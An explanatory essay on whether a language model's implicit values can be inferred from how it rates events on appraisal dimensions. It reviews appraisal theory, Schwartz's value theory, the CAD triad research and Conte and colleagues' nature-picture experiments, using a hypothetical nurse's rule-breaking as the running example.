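# Inferring an AI system's implicit values from how it appraises events

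## Appraisals, values and the idea of reading one from the other

In psychology, an appraisal is a judgment of what an event means for someone, including whether it matters to them, whether it helps or harms them, who caused it, whether it breaks a rule, and what they can do about it. Psychologists developed the idea to explain emotions, but people who care about different things appraise the same event differently, so an appraisal is also a clue to what a person cares about. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can rate events in these ways when asked. Their ratings might show which values a model applies to an event without anyone asking it about values. Researchers have studied each step of that inference, but no published study appears to have carried out all of it for a language model.

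In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient is about to go home and cannot afford the tablets his doctor has prescribed. The ward cupboard holds the same tablets, left over from someone who no longer needs them. Hospital rules require staff to return leftover medicine to the pharmacy for destruction. A nurse knows this but gives the departing patient the tablets anyway.

Two colleagues hear about it and agree on the facts: the rule was clear, the nurse knew it, the tablets were the right ones and in date, and the patient would otherwise have gone without. On a seven-point scale, the first colleague gives "the nurse did wrong" a six and "some good came of it" a three. The second gives them a three and a six. Most obviously, the first may put more weight on keeping rules and the second on helping someone in need. But they may also differ in a belief about consequences that they never discussed.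 For example, the first may expect that once nurses start handing out leftovers, somebody will eventually get the wrong drug. Anyone inferring a difference in values from a difference in ratings has to rule out such differences in belief first.

### What goes into an appraisal

Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, credit Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus with pioneering appraisal theory in the 1960s, though they trace its ideas back to Aristotle, Spinoza and Hume. In the 1980s other psychologists, among them Klaus Scherer and the pair Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth, proposed their own lists of the judgments involved and tested them. (Linguists use "appraisal theory" for something else, the study of how speakers and writers express approval and disapproval.)

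Moors and colleagues define appraisal as assessing what one's surroundings mean for one's well-being, which depends on whether they satisfy or obstruct one's "concerns". These concerns are everything a person cares about, including needs, attachments, current goals, beliefs and values. Appraisals therefore depend partly on values, which is why inferring values from them is appealing. However, they also depend on the other concerns, so a tired nurse and a rested one may appraise the same night shift differently while holding the same values.

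Theorists break the judgment down into appraisal dimensions, each a scale on which people can rate an event. Five matter most here. The sample questions below are shortened from items in the Geneva Emotion Research Group's *Geneva Appraisal Questionnaire (GAQ)* (2002), which is based on Scherer's theory, and in a 1997 study by Scherer whose wording appears in the textbook chapter *Fear*.

| Appraisal dimension | What the rating expresses | Sample question |
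|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | How far an event bears on someone's goals, concerns or values | Would the event have important consequences for you? |
| Goal congruence | Whether the event helps or harms those goals | Did the event help or hinder your plans? |
| Agency | Who or what caused the event and is responsible for it | How far did your own behaviour cause it? Other people's? Chance? |
| Norm compatibility | How far an event or act fits social rules or the judge's own moral standards | Did the actions break laws or social norms? Were they morally acceptable? |
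| Coping potential | How far someone can influence the event or adjust to its consequences | Could you change the consequences, or live with them? |

Some of these contain more than one judgment. *Levels of Valence* sets out Scherer's division of coping potential into three: whether anyone can control the event, whether this particular person has the power to, and whether they can adjust if not. Norm compatibility divides into external standards, such as laws, and internal ones. The nurse's more lenient colleague gives opposite answers on these two, judging that the act broke a rule but was morally fine. Averaging the answers would give a score in the middle of the scale and hide that difference.

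Theorists also disagree about whether norm compatibility is a separate dimension of appraisal. Moors and colleagues report broad agreement on goal relevance, goal congruence, agency, coping potential and certainty about what is happening. Scherer adds norm compatibility to these. Lazarus instead covered it by combining goal congruence with a judgment about which type of goal is involved, so on his scheme the nurse's breach counts as harm to another goal, that of acting as one should. The choice affects what can be inferred from ratings, because most of the dimensions don't identify which value is at stake.

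Emotion researchers work forwards from the appraisal to the feeling. Lazarus linked fear to events that people judge relevant, harmful and hard to cope with. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, give two examples, "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away". Both report a death, but a reader will guess relief from the first and sadness from the second, because the deaths differ in how pleasant they are and how well they fit the writer's goals. Reading values from appraisals means working backwards from the same judgments to the concerns that would explain them.

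### Values as an order of priorities

The most widely tested account of those broader concerns is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular act or object. Schwartz adds that people judge events good or bad by considering whether those events help or hinder the values they cherish. This is nearly the definition of goal congruence, although Schwartz's theory comes from a different line of research.

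Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, which fall along two axes. One axis runs from concern for others to concern for oneself. Benevolence (the welfare of people one deals with often) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) are at the first end, and power and achievement are at the other. The second axis runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism, the tenth value, has elements of both openness to change and concern for oneself. Schwartz arranges all ten in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) reports support for the model in over 500 samples from almost 100 countries.

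The nurse's case is awkward to place on this circle. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes a later version of the theory with 19 narrower values. One is compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations, which the breach plainly goes against. The gift could express caring, which covers devotion to members of one's own group, or concern, which covers equality, justice and protection for everyone, depending on whether the nurse sees the patient as one of her own people or as someone the system has treated unfairly. Benevolence and conformity are also neighbours on the circle, so people can usually pursue both at once, but a case like this one forces a choice between them.

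Because of that choice, how a person ranks values matters more than whether they endorse any one of them. Both colleagues would surely say that helping patients is important and that rules are important. Schwartz argues that almost any act serves some values and works against others, so the trade-off among those values guides a judgment. Raw importance scores can mislead because some people rate nearly everything highly. Suppose one colleague gives caring a 5 and rules a 6 on a six-point scale and averages 5 across all ten values, while the other gives caring a 4 and rules a 3 and averages 3. The first has the higher raw score for caring. But after subtracting each person's own average, one of the corrections Schwartz describes, caring scores 0 for the first colleague and +1 for the second, who is more likely to side with the nurse.

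### What "a model's values" can mean

If someone asks a language model how important honesty is to it, the answer gives the model's stated values. If someone asks what a nurse in a story cared about, the model attributes values to her, and it may do so accurately without giving those values any weight in its other answers. A model's implicit values are how much weight it gives to competing considerations in its own judgments, which researchers estimate without asking it about values. None of these definitions requires a claim about inner experience. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to models, uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and "implicit values" can be read the same way.

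A toy equation shows what such weights are. Let *h* be the amount of help the patient gets and *b* the seriousness of the breach, and suppose a judge's overall rating of the act is

*r* = *w*<sub>help</sub> × *h* − *w*<sub>rule</sub> × *b*.

Implicit values in this sense are the weights *w*, and their ratio determines which consideration outweighs the other. The rating of one event is not enough to identify the weights. With *h* = 3 and *b* = 2, a judge with weights of 1 for both help and rules gives a rating of 1, and so does a judge with weights of 3 for help and 4 for rules. If the breach is milder, with *b* = 1, their ratings differ, at 2 and 5. Real judgments may not follow this simple sum, but inferring the weights would still take more than one event.

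Asking about values directly is simpler than inferring them from appraisals, and it works reasonably well with people. Schwartz considers whether people's self-reports might be lip service, but cites evidence that value scores relate to behaviour, including voting and the choice of a medical specialty. He also cites studies from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to the values they reported. Evaluators cannot assume that this evidence extends to models. Developers fine-tune models to fit human values, and a model can learn the approved answers to questions about values even if its other judgments do not reflect them. The questionnaire may also have appeared in a model's training text, in which case, as Ye and colleagues warn, the model may reproduce a memorised pattern.

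Even honest respondents may also have trouble reporting their values. Schwartz (2022) holds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, and do so mainly when a choice brings cherished values into conflict. His later questionnaire is already somewhat indirect. Respondents read short portraits, for example of someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and say how much like them the person is, without seeing the word "value". Appraisal ratings would be more indirect, since the respondent would judge only an event. They would add to the questionnaires and choice tests that researchers already give to models.

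Schwartz also makes the best objection to the plan. He calls it "hazardous" to infer basic priorities from opinions on specific matters, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. A person who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Answers to specific questions also change with circumstances. One well-known survey sorts people into materialists and postmaterialists, and when researchers replaced its item on rising prices with one on creating jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. A rating of the nurse is this kind of specific response. Schwartz says researchers can get around the problem by asking about many matters across many areas of life and looking for consistencies, though he warns that there may be none to find. That was too expensive for his survey,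 but it is easy to do with a model, and I think this is the main practical argument for trying the method on models.

### Whose appraisal it is, and whether the score means anything

In a first-person appraisal, people rate an event as if it happened to them, and in a third-person appraisal, they rate how it looks to someone else. Troiano and colleagues collected both kinds. They had people describe events from their own lives and rate them on 21 appraisal dimensions, then had other people read some of the 6,600 descriptions and infer the writers' ratings. The readers' ratings are evidence of how well they understood the writers, but only weak evidence of what the readers would have cared about in the writers' place.

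This matters for models because most of the available material is third-person. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a Pennsylvania State University comparison of people and models, lists seven earlier collections of appraisals, five of them purely third-person. A prompt's wording does not always show which kind of appraisal a researcher has obtained. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand emotion, one prompt tells the model to imagine being the person who wrote a story and to answer in the first person, but the task is still to reconstruct a particular stranger's view. The nurse's two colleagues fit neither kind well, because they judge by their own standards an event that did not happen to them. A question about norm compatibility therefore makes sense for them, but one about coping potential hardly does.

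A rating is useful as a measure only if it is reliable, meaning that it comes out much the same across repetitions, raters or contexts. Schwartz's portraits give a sense of how reliable people's answers can be. When students answered them twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany, the correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across the ten values. *Too Categorical to be Human* reports how 72 Americans appraised imagined events. Different people agreed only modestly about the same event (an intraclass correlation of 0.441, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Yet the way each person's ratings differed from the others' was fairly consistent between one half of their events and the other, with a correlation of 0.66, so much of the disagreement was not noise. This pattern would be expected if people bring lasting concerns to the events they judge,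 but a lasting temperament or a tendency to give high ratings could also produce it.

Reliability alone cannot distinguish between those explanations. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Researchers test it by checking whether the score relates to other things as the theory predicts. Schwartz compared his portraits with his older questionnaire, in which people rate values by name. Scores for the same value correlated between 0.44 and 0.70 across the two methods, and each value's score on one method correlated more strongly with its own score on the other than with the score for any different value. Appraisal-based value scores for a model would need to pass a similar test.

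A further difficulty would be whether a construct such as values means the same thing for a model as for a person, which Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. Schwartz derived his ten values from the needs of living organisms, the demands of dealing with other people and the survival of groups. His definition of benevolence concerns the people one is in frequent personal contact with, and it is not obvious who those people would be for a language model.

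## What each appraisal dimension can say about values

How someone appraises an event depends on what they believe about it and what they care about. Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, separates the two by using "knowledge" for a person's beliefs about how things work and treating appraisal as a further step. Two people may know the same facts, but only someone with something to gain or lose will react emotionally. A rating on a seven-point scale combines what a person believes with what they care about, and on some appraisal dimensions it mostly reflects beliefs.

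### What a rating depends on besides values

Goal relevance is the most obvious dimension to check for values, because an event matters only to someone who cares about something it affects. Suppose both of the nurse's colleagues rate the gift of tablets six out of seven for relevance. One is upset that patients leave the ward without medicine they need. The other has applied for the ward manager's job and worries about how an inspector would judge the drug records. Getting the job is a current goal, not a value, and it will stop affecting her ratings once the hospital fills the post.

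A low relevance rating is more informative than a high one because a rating of one implies that the event involves none of the judge's concerns, unless the judge has missed a connection. A six shows only that it involves at least one of them. A colleague who understands what the nurse did and still finds it irrelevant probably cares little about either the rule or the patient.

*From values to emotions* (Conte, Hahnel and Brosch, 2023) summarises Lazarus's theory as holding that relevance determines how intense an emotion is and goal congruence determines whether it is positive or negative. Congruence is easy to interpret when an event bears on one goal, but harder when the event helps one goal and hinders another. *Levels of Valence* gives the example of food that serves someone's health goals but works against their goals for their appearance, and the nurse's gift is mixed in the same way.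 If a researcher asks only whether the gift helped or hindered what a colleague cares about, a rating of four could mean that she is indifferent or that she is badly torn.

People with identical values can give different agency ratings if they know different facts. One colleague says that the nurse caused the breach. The other agrees but rates the hospital's agency nearly as high as the nurse's, because she knows that the pharmacist who could have arranged an emergency supply goes home at five.

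Even when people agree on a cause, they may disagree about what it means. Lazarus makes this objection to theories that predict emotions from causal explanations alone. In Japan, he writes, lack of effort seems to be a more serious charge against someone who fails than lack of ability, whereas Americans feel bad about lacking ability and often use lack of effort as an excuse. A Japanese student and an American one could agree that laziness caused a poor mark but feel very different amounts of shame. Moors and colleagues report that causal judgments differ too, with Japanese people more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and Americans more likely to blame others. This difference might reflect a value such as humility, or what people in each country have learned about why things go wrong.

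Questions about blame reveal more about values than questions about cause. Everyone agrees that the nurse's action broke the rule, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether the judge accepts the patient's need as an excuse, and may also depend on how the judge treats intentions. Psychologists have found conflicting evidence on whether intent matters more in some kinds of moral violation than in others. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) closely repeated a study that had found no significant difference, and found a small but significant one. A difference of that size would be hard to detect in one judge's ratings of a few events.

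Norm compatibility comes closest to a direct question about values, but the answer depends on whether the appraiser knows the rule as well as whether they accept it. A temporary nurse from a hospital that reuses sealed packs might say the gift broke no rule because she has never heard of this one. The more lenient colleague knows the rule but does not think the gift was wrong. *Levels of Valence* allows for both cases, noting that people internalise duties and ideals to different degrees and that some, such as anarchists, form their ideals in opposition to the common moral code.

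Differences in norm ratings between groups are also hard to interpret when people rate different events. The textbook chapter *Anger* describes cross-cultural data in which each person recalled an experience of anger and rated it. Respondents in African countries gave higher ratings for unfairness and immorality than the rest of the sample. They may apply stricter standards, or they may have recalled worse events.

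Coping potential is the least promising of these dimensions because it depends mostly on beliefs about resources. How well the patient would have managed without the gift depends on his savings, his relatives and whether a charity would have paid, whatever the judge values. *Levels of Valence* links a person's power over an event to the resources under their personal control, but adds that power matters only if the person thinks someone could control the event at all. A runner who fails to finish a marathon after four months of training may feel powerless, but not if she decides that nobody could have done it in that time. Personality could also matter, since a worrier and an optimist with the same savings may give different answers. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* reviews research on how such traits relate to appraisals.

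Conte and colleagues predict from this that how strongly a person feels about climate change, for example, should depend both on how far they think it threatens what they care about and on whether they think they can do anything about it. But values should influence the feeling only through the judgment of threat, because being able to act on a problem does not make it more important. Their experiments broadly support this. The part of coping potential that concerns adjustment may be an exception. A nurse who cares about honesty would find it harder to live with having hidden the gift from her manager, so her rating of how well she could adjust would partly reflect that value.

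Ratings of agency and coping potential are still worth collecting because they help researchers check for differences in belief. Suppose the two colleagues agree about who caused the breach, what else the nurse could have done and how the patient would have managed. If they still disagree about whether she acted rightly, a difference in values becomes a more likely explanation.

### Some goal is at stake, but which one?

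Even if two judges shared every belief, their ratings might not show which values they hold, because most appraisal theories treat concerns as interchangeable. For example, Moors and colleagues use Nico Frijda's 1986 definition, "the satisfaction or obstruction of concerns", which applies equally to a threat to someone's reputation and a threat to their child.

Two people could give an event the same ratings on every standard appraisal dimension even though it serves different values for them. The psychologist Jozefien De Leersnyder and colleagues illustrate this with Peter and Jasmine, who both pass a driving test. Suppose Peter wanted to stop relying on his parents for lifts, while Jasmine wanted to prove that she could do something difficult. In Schwartz's terms, passing serves self-direction for Peter and achievement for Jasmine. Yet both could say that the result mattered a great deal,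 that they had hoped for it and that they had brought it about themselves.

This gap exists because theorists designed the dimensions to tell emotions apart. Moors and colleagues point out that two dimensions with two possible ratings each can account for four emotions, and that explaining more emotions generally takes more dimensions or finer scales. A theory of values has to include the difference between losing a job and losing a friend, which a theory of sadness can leave out if both lead to sadness.

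Some of this information comes from the appraisal that Lazarus called "goal content", a judgment about the type of goal involved. In Conte and colleagues' example, anger goes with a goal of self-preservation and guilt with a goal of keeping moral standards. Lazarus also described these kinds of goal as types of ego involvement, which he listed as esteem, moral values, ideals for oneself, meanings and ideas, other people's well-being, and life goals. According to Moors and colleagues, Ira Roseman's theory also includes the type of goal, but Scherer's does not.

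Goal content would help distinguish Peter's values from Jasmine's if the categories were fine enough to separate independence from accomplishment. It would only partly help with the nurse's colleagues. The more lenient one might choose "other people's well-being" while the other chose "moral values", which would distinguish them. But she might also regard helping the sick as a moral value, and then both would choose "moral values" for opposite reasons.

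### Whether an emotion shows which value an event violates

The emotion itself may also identify the value. *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) proposes that violations of three moral codes, identified earlier by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues, provoke different emotions. In this proposal, violating the ethics of autonomy, by harming someone or infringing their rights, typically provokes anger; violating the ethics of community, by failing in a duty or disrespecting a hierarchy, contempt; and violating the ethics of divinity, by doing something impure or degrading or by disrespecting God, disgust.

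If this held in individual cases, it would be useful for inferring values. A colleague's contempt for the nurse would suggest that the colleague cares about the nurse's duty to the hospital, while anger at the nurse would suggest that the colleague thinks the nurse put a patient at risk. A colleague who was angry at the hospital would probably be thinking of the patient's need.

To test the proposal, Rozin and colleagues gave American and Japanese students short descriptions of situations, such as someone stealing a blind person's purse. Some students chose the face a person in the situation would most likely make, and others chose a word for what the person would feel. Across the 27 situations analyzed, students chose the predicted emotion 52.2% of the time on average, compared with the 28.6% expected by chance. The predicted emotion was also the most common choice of the three emotions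 for each moral code, in both countries and for both faces and words.

The link was weaker for the word "contempt". American students chose a contemptuous face for 66% of community violations, but the word for only 28%, and in almost half of cases students in both countries thought that none of the three words fitted. Some individual situations also didn't fit the pattern, such as burning the national flag, which the researchers had classified as a violation of community but for which 60% of the American students' choices were angry faces. Rozin and colleagues had expected exceptions, and claimed only that the relationship would hold when "averaged across many violations". The students were also predicting someone else's reaction, so their answers show what people expect others to feel and are weak evidence of the students' own values.

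Later work casts doubt on the link between disgust and divinity. Three of the five divinity violations in the original study were eating rotten meat, touching a corpse and biting into an apple with a worm in it, which could disgust people who have no concept of sanctity. Royzman, Atanasov and colleagues (2014), in *CAD or MAD?*, therefore used violations that involved no source of infection. Participants expected little nausea or desire to move away, but often a desire to retaliate, which is typical of anger. The results were similar when participants chose faces instead of words, and when the researchers examined the aftermath of a real case of US military personnel burning Korans. Royzman and colleagues conclude that anger is the main response to every kind of moral violation. If so, someone's anger at an act would not show which value they thought it had violated.

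Disgust may instead respond to bad character and anger to bad consequences. *Bad People Alert* (Liu and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) reviews this account along with five others. If it is right, a disgusted colleague and an angry one might hold the same values, with the first thinking about what sort of person the nurse is and the second about what could happen to the patient. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that some emotions tend, on average, to go with some kinds of violation, but it is too weak to infer a value from one person's reaction to one event.

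### Norms and values as a separate check

In Scherer's theory, norm compatibility is the last of four checks. They ask how relevant an event is, what it implies, how well one can cope, and what it means for one's self-concept and for social norms and values. *The role of interest in the transmission of social values* quotes Scherer's wording of these questions. Asking separately about external and internal standards would help a researcher to distinguish knowledge of a rule from acceptance of it, as these invented ratings show:

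| Judge | "The act broke the rules" | "The act was wrong by my own standards" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter colleague | 7 | 6 | Knows the rule and agrees with its verdict |
| More lenient colleague | 7 | 3 | Knows the rule but thinks something else outweighs it |
| Temporary nurse | 2 | 3 | Does not know the rule |

The lenient colleague and the temporary nurse give the same rating when asked about their own standards, and only their answers to the question about rules show that their reasons differ. The lenient colleague's low score still does not identify what outweighs the rule for her. She may care about the patient, which would fit benevolence or universalism, or she may dislike managers telling nurses what to do, which would fit self-direction.

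A person's own standards may also conflict with each other. *Levels of Valence* describes a field engineer for whom carrying a purse fits her identity as a woman but clashes with her identity at work. The nurse might likewise feel that the gift met her standards as a carer but violated her standards as an employee. A single rating for internal standards would hide that conflict, just as a single rating for goal congruence would.

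In *Appraising value* (2014), Tobias Brosch and David Sander propose bringing Schwartz's values directly into appraisal theory. They were commenting on a theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who explains emotions as responses to rewards and punishers and attributes differences in what people find rewarding to genetic variation. Brosch and Sander argue that Rolls omits a point appraisal theory can supply, that an event's significance for a person's core values helps determine both emotions and decisions. They describe the last step of appraisal as checking the event against social norms and the person's core values, which they take to be Schwartz's ten. A gift of tablets would therefore matter differently to a person who ranks benevolence highest than to one who ranks conformity highest.

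In one of Brosch and Sander's studies, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. People with more self-centred values gave less than people with more altruistic ones, and some of their reward-processing brain regions were more active when they could receive money. The result fits the proposal, but the study measured donations and brain activity, so it does not show that values affect appraisal ratings. Brosch and Sander also leave open whether core values are merely a person's conscious picture of inherited differences in what they find rewarding.

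Their proposal specifies where values belong in the theory, but it does not settle how to measure them. One question about "your core values" would have the same defect as a question about goals, because the answer would not show which value was at stake. Ten questions, one for each value, would remove the ambiguity, but they would also reveal which values the researcher was interested in, which using appraisals is meant to avoid.

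### Comparing ratings across events

We can instead keep the general questions and vary the events. In the made-up example below, three people rate how much each event matters to them. All three give the nurse's gift a six, but one cares most about rules, another about people in need, and a third about safety.

| Event | Cares most about rules | Cares most about people in need | Cares most about safety |
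|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse gives a patient leftover tablets | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A clerk accepts a harmless form a day after the deadline | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A family cannot afford to heat its home | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| A playground swing passes inspection with a loose bolt | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Reactions to the nurse's gift can't distinguish these people because the gift is relevant to all three concerns, but reactions to the other events can. Comparing events also identifies people who rate everything highly, since their scores would be high in every row. Experimenters could also change one feature of an event at a time and estimate how much weight each person gives that feature.

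Beliefs can still distort the pattern. Someone who suspects the clerk of taking bribes will rate the late form as important even if they care little about deadlines. Questions about cause and consequences could expose the suspicion.

Researchers also have to decide in advance which value each event bears on, and respondents may see the event differently. When Rozin and colleagues asked other students which moral code each of their situations violated, the most popular answer attracted an average of only 43% of Americans and 40% of Japanese. The researchers had considered pushing into a queue a violation of other people's rights, but students in both countries most often saw it as a breach of community. Rozin and colleagues give another example of how this can happen. A young person who fails to defer to an elder breaks a communal duty, but anyone who thinks elders have a right to respect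 can also see this as violating that right. Researchers could reduce the problem by using several events for each value and checking beforehand how people interpret them. They could then drop events on which people disagreed, such as the queue, or give them less weight.

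## Studies that measure people's values and then their reactions

If values shape appraisals, people who care a lot about something should react more strongly than others to events that affect it, but not to events that don't. Psychologists can check this by measuring people's values first and their reactions later. Conte and colleagues did this in three experiments on concern for nature. They write that theorists of emotion and of values had both long assumed such a link, but there was little evidence for it.

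### Reactions to pictures of nature

Participants first rated four values as guiding principles in their lives: respecting the Earth, unity with nature, protecting the environment and preventing pollution. The scale ran from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), and the researchers averaged the four ratings. In Schwartz's theory, these values are part of universalism.

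About six weeks later, 121 students at the University of Geneva came to a laboratory one at a time and looked at 50 pictures. Because of technical problems, the analysis included only 116 of them. Some pictures showed pleasant natural scenes, such as a beautiful landscape, and others showed damage to nature, such as a polluted beach. For comparison, the students also saw pleasant and unpleasant pictures that had little to do with nature, such as a city skyline and a dirty room, and neutral ones, such as a padlock on a door. Someone who feels everything intensely will react strongly to both the beach and the dirty room, but someone who cares about nature in particular should react more to the beach.

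The students rated each picture from "very relaxing" to "very exciting" while electrodes on two fingers recorded their skin conductance. Skin conductance rises when people sweat, so it indicates arousal without relying on what they say.

The ratings supported the prediction for unpleasant pictures. Concern for nature predicted more intense reactions to damaged nature (standardized slope .09) but not to other unpleasant scenes (−.02). Students whose concern for nature was one standard deviation higher reported reactions to damaged nature that were .09 standard deviations more intense on average, or about a seventh of a point on the six-point scale. For pleasant pictures, values made no more difference to ratings of nature than to ratings of other scenes.

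Skin conductance showed the opposite pattern. The students' values were more strongly related to it for pleasant nature pictures (slope = .07) than for other pleasant pictures (−.01), but there was no such difference for unpleasant pictures. The two slopes differed significantly, but neither was statistically significant on its own.

Conte and colleagues call this split surprising, because skin conductance should reflect how strong an emotion is, whether or not it is pleasant. They suggest that sweating may have reflected how rewarding the students found a landscape, while the ratings reflected how threatening they found pollution. The rating scale may also partly explain the split. Both its ends describe strong feelings, so a student deeply moved by a peaceful landscape might have chosen "very relaxing", which counted as the lowest intensity. Pleasant nature pictures did average only 2.1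 out of 6. However, the scale can't explain why skin conductance didn't single out the polluted beaches.

For the second experiment, the researchers replaced the scale with one from 0 (no emotional reaction) to 7 (extremely intense). They showed the same pictures online to 211 Geneva students, about twelve weeks after measuring their values. The third experiment repeated the second with 270 French adults, because Conte and colleagues suspected that psychology students were too alike in their concern for nature to show the full effect of that concern. A market research company had recruited the adults to resemble the population in age, income and education. Their two sessions were two weeks apart.

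The table gives the slopes for the cases where values predicted reactions to nature pictures differently from reactions to other pictures, and for one informative case where they did not.

| Experiment and measure | Pleasant pictures: nature / other | Unpleasant pictures: nature / other |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ratings | No significant difference | .09 / −.02 |
| 1, skin conductance | .07 / −.01 | No significant difference |
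| 2, ratings | .05 / −.02 | .07 / .03 |
| 3, ratings | .08 / .03 | .10 / .10 (no difference) |

Five of the eight comparisons came out as predicted. The most worrying failure is the last one, because it comes from the largest and most varied sample. French adults who cared more about nature reacted more strongly to polluted beaches, but also to dirty rooms, and by exactly the same amount.

One possible reason is that some people give high ratings to everything, so they would rate nature as supremely important in the questionnaire and also report intense feelings about any unpleasant picture. Schwartz's correction for this habit requires a score for every value, but the score here was a plain average of four items about nature. However, the habit should also have affected ratings of pleasant pictures without nature, where the slope was only .03 and not significant. People who care about nature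 may instead be more sensitive to unpleasant things in general, or may dislike dirt wherever they see it.

The effects are small even in the successful comparisons. In the first experiment, students one standard deviation above average in concern for nature rated pictures of damaged nature less than a third of a point higher than students one standard deviation below average. By contrast, the average ratings of damaged nature and neutral pictures differed by 1.2 points. A single reaction therefore depends far more on the event than on the person's values, at least within a group of fairly similar people.

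### How much of the link runs through relevance

Emotional intensity is not an appraisal, so these slopes are only indirect evidence of whether appraisals reveal values. But in the second and third experiments, participants also appraised every picture. Three questions about relevance asked whether what the picture showed was important to them, touched on their goals and concerns, and could affect their well-being. Three more asked whether they were responsible for it, could influence it and could change it for the better. The researchers used the second set to measure control, although it combines agency with coping potential.

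The relevance ratings separated nature from other subjects more sharply than the emotion ratings did. In the second experiment, students reported feelings almost as intense about other unpleasant pictures as about damaged nature (3.9 against 4.5 on the scale from 0 to 7), but they rated the other pictures only half as relevant (2.2 against 4.4). A dirty room can disgust someone without affecting anything they care about. This is a reason to ask for appraisals instead of inferring values from emotions alone. However, the averages for responsibility and control differed almost as much (1.7 against 3.6), perhaps because people feel they share the blame for pollution but not for a stranger's mess.

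Appraisals of relevance and control both predicted how intensely people felt. The slopes for relevance were .32 in the second experiment and .45 in the third, compared with .15 and .19 for control. Conte and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables passes through a third. They expected values to affect emotion through relevance but not through control.

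In the second experiment, relevance accounted for 49% of the extra effect that values had on reactions to pictures of damaged nature, compared with other unpleasant pictures. It did not account for a significant part of the effect for pleasant pictures. In the third experiment, it accounted for 44% of the extra effect for pleasant nature pictures. Control did not account for a significant part of the effect in any of these cases.

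The results for unpleasant pictures in the third experiment are harder to interpret. Conte and colleagues report that relevance carried 10% of the effect and that control, contrary to their prediction, carried 28%. The share is the indirect effect (the part that passes through the appraisal) divided by the total, which is the indirect effect plus whatever direct effect remains:

share = indirect ÷ (indirect + direct).

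For the same kind of picture in the second experiment, the indirect and direct effects both round to .02, which gives a share of 50%, close to the reported 49%. In the third experiment, the indirect effect was again .02 but the direct effect was .00, which gives a share of about 100%. A share of 10% would require a total effect of around .2, far larger than any difference between nature and other pictures in these experiments, so the "10%" may be a misprint for 100%. The 28% for control is unreliable because the indirect effect was only .003 and the direct effect was close to zero, and a tiny change in either would greatly alter the share.

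This arithmetic also makes the failure in the third experiment look less serious. The table's slopes for the last two experiments come from statistical models that already include relevance and control, so they show what values predict among people who gave a picture the same appraisals. The two slopes of .10 mean that values had no further special connection with damaged nature once the researchers had accounted for those appraisals. The significant indirect effect is the part of the result that matters for inferring values from relevance ratings. It suggests that people who cared more about nature found damaged nature more relevant than others did, and that this difference was larger than for other unpleasant scenes.

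That margin was also small. An indirect effect is the product of two slopes, one from values to relevance and one from relevance to emotion. Dividing the indirect effect of .02 by the second slope (.32 or .45) gives only about .04 to .06 for the first. This estimate is rough because the published effects have only two decimal places, but most of the variation in relevance ratings almost certainly came from something other than how much people cared about nature.

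There are also two reasons to be cautious about the link with relevance. First, the questions overlap. Asking people whether a polluted beach shows "something important to you" is similar to asking whether preventing pollution is important to them, so a person who wants to be consistent might give matching answers. Second, participants rated relevance and emotion for the same picture in the same session, so someone who had just reported a strong feeling may have concluded that the picture must matter to them. Mediation analysis assumes that values influence appraisals, which then influence emotions, but it can't establish that order. Conte and colleagues defend the order on the grounds that values are more stable than emotions and that they measured values weeks earlier. This makes it unlikely that a reaction to a picture changed someone's values, but it doesn't show whether appraisal or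 emotion came first.

In *Contributions of Motivational Orientation to Appraisal and Emotion* (2000), Leslie Griner and Craig Smith had already related people's motives, rather than their values, to how relevant those people judged a situation to be. Their work supports the same step of the argument, but a motive can be much narrower than a value. For example, a lasting wish for company would make a party relevant to someone without showing whether they put other people's welfare above their own.

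### From caring about something to a particular emotion

Most appraisal theories treat concerns as interchangeable, so a relevance rating can show that a concern is at stake without showing which one. Some psychologists have therefore studied whether different values go with different emotions. They have measured values in two ways, which Conte (2023), in *The dynamics of values and emotions in the environmental domain*, calls centrality and activation. Centrality is how strongly someone endorses a value as a guiding principle in life, and activation is how prominent the value is in a particular situation. A nurse might rank obedience to rules low in general but focus on it while an inspector is on the ward.

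In *Emotions and Concerns* (2018), Jozefien De Leersnyder and colleagues compared the values at stake in particular situations with the types of emotion people felt, and found that the two tended to go together.

This helps identify which goal is at stake, but it doesn't show that lasting priorities influence emotions. Someone who ranks loyalty low can still recognise that a quarrel with a friend is about loyalty, and feel guilty afterwards. People may also have inferred the relevant value from the emotion itself. For example, a colleague who is furious with the nurse may decide afterwards that patient safety was at stake, because that would justify the fury.

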